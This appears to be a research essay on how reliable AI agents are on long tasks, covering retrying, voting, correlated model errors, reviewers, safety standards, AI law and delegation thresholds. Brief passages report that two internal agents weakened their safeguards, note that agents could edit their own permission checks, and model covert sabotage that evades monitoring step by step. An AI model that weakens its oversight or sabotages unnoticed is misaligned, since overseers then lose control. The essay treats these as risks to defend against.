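Checking only the finished task would in theory be almost as reliable, but it would take more work. If the checker still caught 90% of bad results, 91% of the work that passed would be right. But one bad stage would mean redoing the whole task, so the agent would do about 14 stages of work on average instead of 8.6. A fault from the second stage is also likely to be harder to find after six more stages have been built on it.

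The formula assumes that every attempt at a stage has a 92% chance of success, even after earlier failures. Suppose instead that the agent can never do 4% of stages and fails the others just often enough to keep the average at 92%. It will resubmit an impossible stage until the checker misses the fault, and the chance of a correct result drops from 93% to 70%. Limiting the agent to three attempts at each stage would help, because 73% of the impossible stages would then go to a person instead of being wrongly accepted.

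### What retrying costs

If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average. For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, the number of attempts depends heavily on whether the hazard is constant or falls as in Hamilton's Weibull fit:

| Task length | Attempts per success, constant hazard | Attempts per success, Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
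|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 20 hours | 4 | 2.9 |
| 40 hours | 16 | 4.9 |
| 80 hours | 256 | 11 |

Suppose each attempt by the agent costs $20 per human-hour of the task, and a person would cost $100 per hour. The agent is then cheaper if it needs fewer than five attempts, which holds for tasks of up to 23 hours under constant hazard and 41 hours under the Weibull model.

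That leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt worked. If reviewing an attempt takes a person a fifth as long as doing the task, each attempt costs another $20 per human-hour, and the limits drop to 13 and 16 hours. Even if the agent were free, the cost of review would keep the limits at 23 and 41 hours. Cheaper models therefore make longer tasks worth retrying only up to those limits, unless review gets cheaper too.

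Dividing by an average success rate can also be misleading. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, its average is 50%, which suggests two attempts per success. Completing every task would take an average of 5.6 attempts per task, with nearly all the attempts spent on the hard half. On tasks like the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run, retrying would never end.

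Retrying also requires recognising failure. If an agent retries a 40-hour task until a checker who catches 90% of bad attempts accepts the result, the accepted work is right 72% of the time under the Weibull model and only 40% of the time under constant hazard. These rates are low because so many failures come up for review before a success does. The same checker gave much better results in the eight-stage example because most of the work there was good to begin with.

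Finally, a failed attempt must have no lasting effects. Each success on a 40-hour task comes with an average of 15 failures under constant hazard or 4 under the Weibull model. If one failure in 100 did permanent damage, there would be about 15 such incidents per 100 completed tasks under constant hazard, or 4 under the Weibull model. Retrying is therefore safe for an agent that works on a copy of the database but not for one that emails customers.

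### A million steps without an error

Where answers are easy to compare, voting can replace a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

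The system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh agent, in this experiment a call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER collects answers to the same step until one is three votes ahead of every other. It throws out any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these tended to come from confused reasoning.

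If each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, an agent working alone would have practically no chance of making a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise that chance to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

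MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake, using at least three million model calls. The votes seem to have been close to independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, and answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

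The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. The position of the disks contained everything an agent needed to know about earlier moves, so there was no long history to confuse it. Each step had one right answer that a program could match exactly, and nearly all the steps were equally easy. Wrong votes also did no harm, because no disk moved until the vote was over.

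Small steps were essential. If an agent made errors on 1% of moves and had to return 1,000 moves at a time, the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much by the researchers' formula, because very few of the long answers would be entirely right.

Open-ended work has few of these features. Two good designs for an experiment may share almost no sentences, so somebody has to judge whether they amount to the same answer, and may judge wrongly. Meyerson and colleagues left steps that need new ideas to future work. Their agents also voted on how to break a problem down in a preliminary trial, but the problems were multiplications of large numbers, which have exact answers.

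*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a theory of why splitting a task and cross-checking the parts works, with MAKER as an example. The theory covers checks that can soundly certify an answer, but not debates between agents, whose arguments can be persuasive and wrong. MAKER is therefore encouraging for applying a fixed written policy to a million customer records, but it gives little reason to expect the same reliability in a million-step research project.

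### Programs that fail together

Engineers proposed voting between programs long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

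But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed. This is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Here the cause was often the difficulty of the problem itself. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these angles. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and programs from different universities failed together.

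Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, while 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

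Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 across all possible trios. However, one program had 10,469 failures and the other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. Voting helped much less with the most common shared mistake. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, probably in most cases because they drew a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. A trio fails on those inputs if at least two of its members have the fault, which is true of 31% of trios, whereas 38% of single programs have the fault. If more than half the programs had shared it, voting would have made failure on those inputs more likely.

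Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similarly modest gain from voting over a wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems, and the researchers discarded any that failed basic tests. A single remaining solution passed every further test 88% of the time. Voting raised that to 90% with three solutions and 91% with five, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided most on unusual inputs, where voting would be most useful.

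Two versions can also be used to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs run on separate processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. The crew then relies on backup procedures, so the system doesn't have to work out which program was right. An agent system could similarly stop and ask a person whenever two runs disagree. It would avoid acting on many errors, but not on those that both runs shared.

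### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the other, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

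The agreement was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. This may be partly because the questions that accurate models still get wrong are mostly ones with a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't assume that better models will be more independent checkers.

A vote can be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. On questions that some models got wrong, an average of 87% of those models chose the same wrong answer.

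*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this loss. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same correction that applies to repeated runs of one task, nine such judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges could never raise this above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings, and agreement may be stronger evidence when the facts are clear-cut.

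AI models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the problem. No vote or choice between models can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that in open-ended mathematics, coding and science, such questions were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as the pairwise correlations implied. Multiple-choice tests had almost no such questions. The difference held even when the same science questions were asked in both formats, perhaps because at least one model will usually guess the right option. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so multiple-choice results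 probably overstate how much voting would help them.

### AI reviewers

Shared errors also weaken a checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

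*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose an agent and its checker each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the checker would catch 90% of the agent's mistakes. In one set of measurements, based on the models' internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. The table applies these figures to the eight-stage task:

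| Checker | Agent's errors caught | All eight stages are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, accepts 10% of false claims | 90% | 93% |
| Same family, accepts 10% | 58% | 75% |
| Different family, accepts 10% | 67% | 80% |
| Same family, accepts 5% | 71% | 82% |

In this example, a more accurate checker from the same family beats a less accurate one from a different family. Similarly, in the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim, because the models' accuracy varied much more than the correlation did. A company choosing a reviewer for its agent should therefore consider accuracy before model family.

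In the worst comparison, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The researchers used opposed pairs of claims, exactly one of which was true, so half the claims they tested were false. The share would be lower for an agent whose claims were mostly true. The pairs also make it possible to detect some shared errors without an answer key. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. In the same comparison, this test could show that at least 11% of the accepted claims were false. It can't detect errors when models consistently accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one.

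A reviewer's own ability also biases its verdicts. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. If a company upgrades its agent but keeps the old reviewer, the reviewer may therefore reject more good work.

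All these models judged short answers. Reviewing a day of an agent's work means reading files, commands and a written report together, and a reviewer could do much better or worse at that than at grading single claims.

### Human reviewers and rare errors

People already do a lot of this checking, as the frequent interventions in OpenAI's records show. Their advantage over a second model is that their mistakes overlap less. By Kohli's measure, human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sets of items where the nine models gave 2.2 to 2.5.

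That advantage helps only if people notice the errors. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, users expected the most severe kinds of failure to be the hardest to spot. People may also pay less attention as an agent improves. Zhao and colleagues feared this would happen to safety drivers in self-driving cars.

The eight-stage task gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the agent improves from 92% to 99% per stage. If the reviewer still caught 90% of bad stages, the whole task would succeed 99.2% of the time. If the reviewer had grown used to good work and caught only half, it would succeed 96% of the time, with about five times as many failures. In that case the agent's errors would fall eightfold, but bad results would fall only from 7% to 4%. The 50% is an assumption, not a measured rate for people who review agents.

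The decline would also be hard to notice. If the agent gets 99% of stages right, a reviewer sees on average one real error per 100 stages, so months could pass before anyone could tell from the record that the reviewer was missing half the errors. Planting errors in the normal work would reveal this sooner and give the reviewer something to find, but someone has to prepare each one and remove it afterwards.

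Checks that don't depend on someone reading the work are less prone to these problems. A test that runs the program, or a query that looks for the refund in the database, works as well on the thousandth task as on the first. False successes were far rarer in Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, than in the airline and retail tasks.

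## Standards and laws: what reliability is demanded of machines and of AI agents

An automatic check can still fail, so someone has to decide how often it may. In older industries, engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without protection, decide how often they can tolerate it, and design the protection to reduce the first rate to the second.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, applies this method to safety functions, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. IEC (2022), the commission that publishes the standard, gives the example of a hazard that would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety function that cuts the risk 80-fold makes that once in 800 years. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how much they reduce risk:

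| Level | Risk reduction | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

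The per-demand limits apply to functions needed at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the per-hour limits to those that work more often or all the time. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide to the related machinery standard, lists the same hourly limits for SIL 1 to SIL 3. The two scales roughly agree, because a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour adds up to about 9% over a year.

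The choice of scale can determine whether an agent meets SIL 1. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and works five times as fast as a person. If its owner needs it once a year, its 1% failure rate is at the strict end of SIL 1. If it works continuously, it fails about once every 160 hours, which is 625 times the maximum rate SIL 1 allows. Even if only one failure in 100 were dangerous, the rate would still be about six times the maximum.

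The hourly limits in Pilz's guide also cover only random hardware failures, the kind caused by parts wearing out. IEC separates these from systematic failures, which come from faulty specifications, software errors, human mistakes and modifications. Nearly all of an agent's failures are systematic, and for these IEC 61508 mainly prescribes careful development. In a study IEC cites of 34 control-system incidents, the primary cause was the specification in 44% and a change made after the equipment entered service in another 20%. An agent's user writes a new specification with every request, and its developer may change the model several times a year.

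The standard is more useful for the safeguards around an agent than for the agent itself. Suppose an agent would try to delete a live database about once every two years, and the owner can tolerate losing it once in 400 years. The owner needs a permission check that fails at most once in 200 attempts, which is a SIL 2 requirement. The agent needs no rating, but the owner needs a cautious estimate of how often it would try to delete the database.

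However, a coding agent may be able to edit its own permission check, unlike a pressure vessel, which can't edit the program that opens its relief valve. Two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened safeguards. The calculation therefore holds only if the check runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Aviation sets a limit for each kind of failure according to its worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for large aircraft, gives these limits:

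| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

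Regulators derived the last figure from accident records. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance equally among them. This gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure, which is 100 times stricter than the target for the whole aircraft.

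Nobody has a comparable record for agents. The division also depends on a nearly complete list of the ways an aircraft's systems can cause a crash. Engineers can draw up that list because they know what each system is for. Hours of agent work also vary more than flight hours, since one agent might spend an hour formatting slides and another might spend it moving a bank's customer records.

The FAA also requires more than the numbers as proof of safety. No single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is, and manufacturers must remove dangerous hidden faults as far as is practical. These two rules suit agents better than the billion-hour figure because an overseer can apply them without measuring anything. If one mistaken command can destroy a company's only copy of its data, the setup breaks the single-failure rule even if the agent has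 never made that mistake. A backup that the agent can't alter would fix this, but only if someone checks that the backup still works, because its failure could otherwise stay hidden until the company needs it.

### Why aviation software has no required failure rate

An aircraft maker can use records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will break. There is no agreed way to make such an estimate for design errors, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, and every software fault is a design error. Testing can't show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. In practice, random testing can only confirm failure rates down to about one in 10,000 uses, according to Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

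Aviation regulators ask for evidence of how the software was made. The standard they recognise, DO-178C, assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect a malfunction could have (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Level E has no objectives to meet. At the higher levels, developers must show, for instance, that they can trace each requirement to the code and that their tests exercise the program thoroughly, and independent staff must carry out more of the checks.

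This work is only loosely tied to a failure rate. Rushby counted the objectives in the previous version, DO-178B, which had 28 at level D, 57 at C, 65 at B and 66 at A. From level B to level A, the acceptable failure rate for the aircraft function drops a hundredfold, while the software must meet only one more objective and undergo more independent checking. Yet the results have been good. When Rushby wrote, software was the likely cause of only one airliner accident, an A330's sudden dives near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. He found that the serious problems always came from flawed requirements, which the programmers had implemented correctly.

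Rushby's explanation is that careful development raises the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If an assessor judges the two quantities separately, the chance of failure on any one use is at most

*P*(imperfect) × *P*(fails, if imperfect)

If an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect, and tests show that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses if it is not, then the chance of failure per use is at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this by testing alone would take ten times as much testing.

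This doesn't help with a language model. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "never invent a figure" to particular numbers among the billions in the model. Nobody thinks these models are perfect either, so *P*(imperfect) is 1 and all the evidence has to come from testing and use. Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. An agent gets many of its requirements from users who have done no safety analysis.

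The method can work for a simple program that watches the agent. Rushby notes that an aircraft maker may be able to use a level C program with a level A monitor instead of building the whole system to level A. The probabilities also combine more easily than when models check one another, because two models may both fail on the same hard case, while a perfect monitor never fails. If an agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the chance that a forbidden payment goes through is at most 1 in 100,000 per task.

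The requirement is again the weak point. A monitor that perfectly blocks payments over $10,000 will still allow ten payments of $9,000. It also can't check whether an allowed payment went to the right supplier, unless someone can write a rule for identifying that supplier.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety to be better with them than without them. The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the consultation was open until 9 September and expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

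How demanding a human standard is depends heavily on which drivers it uses. Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the careful and competent driver is a higher standard. The consultation cites Waymo's finding that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If careful drivers had half as many such crashes as the average, Waymo's cars would have 70% fewer than careful drivers.

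Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government decided against one because small trials wouldn't produce enough data to show whether a vehicle had met it, human crash rates vary by road and place, and collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are in use. The draft instead has ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and staying within the conditions the vehicle was designed for. Developers can support an application with simulations, track tests and road tests. The transport secretary decides whether to authorise the vehicle and must report on the whole fleet's performance every year.

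The government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. A driving examiner makes the same inference about people, and a short test is enough because people have so much in common. Someone who handles a busy roundabout well will almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. A machine that handles the roundabout well is less certain to do so, because it may have faults no competent driver has, and this makes the yearly monitoring an essential part of the scheme.

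The inference is weaker still for agents. An agent that could pass an accountancy exam might still invent a figure when a tool fails, and the exam wouldn't reveal this because few accountants do it. A general-purpose agent would also need a different human standard for each job, and many jobs have no equivalent of a driving test.

### When nobody fixes the task in advance

All three approaches assume the system's job is known in advance. A relief valve has one function, flight software has written requirements, and Britain will authorise a vehicle only for the conditions it was designed for. By contrast, a general-purpose agent might summarise a contract and change a payroll system on the same day, using the same model and some of the same tools.

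Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. For an agent, they would write a procedure like the ones companies give human operators, listing permitted tools, forbidden actions and points where the agent must stop and ask. They would enforce it through permissions the agent can't waive, treating the agent like "an untrusted service account". They also count it as a success when an agent hands a question to a person because it can't support a conclusion.

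Permissions make the problem manageable because an organisation can list what an agent can change, even if it can't list every task. It can then apply the severity tables to those changes. An agent that can only read files and write drafts can't directly delete a database, whatever someone asks it to do. But permissions limit only direct damage, and a wrong number in a draft report could still lead a manager to make an expensive decision.

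Under Britain's draft principles, a vehicle should recognise when it may leave its permitted conditions. Relying on AI agents to do the same would be risky, because the confidence of the most accurate agent in the Princeton study's GAIA tests was little better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

### AI laws and guidance

None of the main AI laws that bear on agents sets a required success rate:

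| Law or guidance | Reliability figure | Who measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | None, but the provider must declare accuracy | The provider | Tests, technical documents, logs |
| California's SB 53 | None | The developer | Published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | The developer | Published safety framework, incident reports |
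| NIST guidance | None | Whoever chooses to follow it | Tests and monitoring suited to the use |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a reliability standard for AI agents. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires them to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set beforehand. A provider could therefore choose 90% or 99.9%, as long as it could defend the choice as appropriate to the system's purpose.

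Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it. The provider also has to design for the risk that they will trust it too much. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no such rule for long agent tasks and doesn't say how often someone should check an agent that runs for three days, although being able to stop the agent is of little use if nobody checks it until the third day.

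These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, whether an agent is covered will depend largely on its intended purpose. An agent that maintains an online shop's software generally wouldn't be covered, even though it could destroy the shop's records.

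California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and it requires incident reports within 72 hours.

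An agent that ruined one customer's accounts would normally fall far below California's threshold. Neither state requires developers to publish how many tasks their agents attempted, so the incident reports won't give a failure rate even for the events they cover. These laws may reduce the risk of a disaster, but a company can learn almost nothing from them about whether an agent can be left to close its monthly accounts.

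NIST, the US standards institute, issues voluntary guidance. Pan and colleagues describe its risk management framework as useful for organising tasks from assigning responsibility to measuring and reducing risks. A 2026 NIST draft on testing sets out four stages: state the objective, build an evaluation for the setting, take the measurements and question the evidence. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, covers gaps in current practice but sets no pass mark. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, began with security, identity and ways for agents to work together. Knowing which agent took an action, and on whose authority, would make failures easier to trace but wouldn't show how often they happen.

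At this stage, a standard way of recording agents' results might help people who delegate tasks to them more than a legal minimum for reliability would. A single minimum for all agents would be too strict for drafting emails and too lax for making payments, and a provider could meet it by testing on easy tasks.

### Safety frameworks and dangerous abilities

The frameworks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require are a developer's own rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic applies its rules in risk reports. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

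Tests for dangerous abilities can reasonably use a success rate that would be far too low for delegation. Suppose a model breaks into one kind of computer system on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, and the chance of getting in within 22 attempts is 90%. A company that wants the same model to do three such jobs in a row, perhaps to test its own defences, needs every attempt to succeed. The relevant measure is then pass^k, and the chance of three successes is 1 in 1,000.

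The success rate that counts as dangerous should depend on how much time and risk a failed attempt involves for the attacker. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked and may be able to repeat it in seconds. Someone using a model's advice to make a weapon might need weeks of laboratory work to discover a mistake, and each attempt could attract the police. A 10% success rate is therefore more alarming for hacking. Neither crossing a danger threshold nor staying below it shows that an agent is reliable or safe to leave alone with ordinary work.

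### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, complicate this distinction, because an agent may not be able to retry if people are watching for sabotage. The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, as an aviation engineer might.

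Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

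The argument that an agent is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as agents become more reliable. Suppose an act of sabotage takes 20 steps, and people stop the agent if they notice any of them. An agent that goes unnoticed at each step 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. Users also want agents that can carry out many steps without a slip, because long, legitimate tasks require it. A developer that makes its agents more useful for long work may therefore also lose its main reason for calling them safe.

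METR's reviews of the automated research section in Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it can be to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the February version didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR had much more access to private data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report.

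Outside reviewers have less power in AI than in aviation, where the manufacturer supplies the evidence but the FAA decides whether the aircraft complies and can refuse to certify it. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change their conclusions. But METR could do no more than publish its disagreement.

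## Setting a reliability threshold before a long task is delegated

AI laws don't set a required success rate, so whoever delegates a task has to choose one. The right rate depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do compared with the benefit of a success.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose success on a task gains *G*, failure loses *L*, and not delegating is worth nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive when

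*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For a gain of $100, the rule gives these thresholds. The last column converts them into task lengths for an agent that succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks and has a constant hazard rate.

| Loss from a failure | Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 10 hours |
| $10,000 | 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| $1,000,000 | 99.99% | 5 seconds |

The reliability threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, and each tenfold increase in that ratio adds about one nine (for example, from 99% to 99.9%). An overseer who can estimate the ratio to within a factor of three therefore knows the threshold to within about half a nine.

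The loss is usually harder to estimate than the gain. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't, so a team's estimate could depend on which failures its members have experienced. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest two better sources for insurers' estimates. One is the cost of similar mistakes by people, since a data leak costs much the same whoever causes it. The other is red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent fail as badly as possible.

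The estimate should also include losses that fall on other people. Xu, Dai and colleagues point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for the damage their agents cause. If a failure costs $10,000 but the company using the agent bears only $1,000 of it, the company's break-even reliability is 91% instead of 99%. The same can happen inside a company. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models an employer with more at stake than the worker who decides how carefully to check the AI's output. This difference in stakes is a reason not to leave the threshold to whoever saves time by delegating.

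### Why shorter tasks may not help

The table above keeps the gain at $100 for every task, but a shorter task usually gains less. Suppose the same agent saves $100 for each human-hour of work, and any failure costs $10,000:

| Task length | Gain | Highest acceptable failure rate | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | 0.99% | 6.7% |
| 6 minutes | $10 | 0.10% | 0.69% |
| 36 seconds | $1 | 0.01% | 0.07% |

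If the hazard is constant, the agent fails about seven times too often at every task length, because making a task ten times shorter cuts both the failure rate and the gain about tenfold. If the hazard falls with task length, as METR's data suggest, short tasks are even less worthwhile, because shortening a task reduces the failure rate by less than it reduces the gain.

This agent breaks even on short tasks only if a failure costs less than about $1,440. If failures cost more, the delegator has to make them cheaper or catch more of them before the work is worth delegating, even in smaller pieces. Short tasks can help with both, since a person can check a small piece of work quickly and a mistake has less time to spread.

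### Checking and the human alternative

Suppose a check costs *k* and catches a share *c* of failures, and rejected work is worth nothing. Delegating with a check is then worthwhile when

*p* > (*k* + (1 − *c*)*L*) / (*G* + (1 − *c*)*L*)

If a success gains $100 and a failure loses $10,000, an agent must succeed about 99% of the time for delegation to break even. Adding a $10 check that catches 90% of failures lowers that threshold to 91.8%.

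The same check also raises the reliability the agent needs before it can work unchecked. Checking is worthwhile as long as the average loss it prevents, (1 − *p*)*cL*, is greater than its cost, *k*. In this example, that holds until the agent is 99.89% reliable, so the agent should get no work below 91.8%, checked work between 91.8% and 99.89%, and unchecked work only above 99.89%. A company with a cheap, effective check can start using an agent much earlier than a company without one, but should wait until the agent is more reliable before it stops checking.

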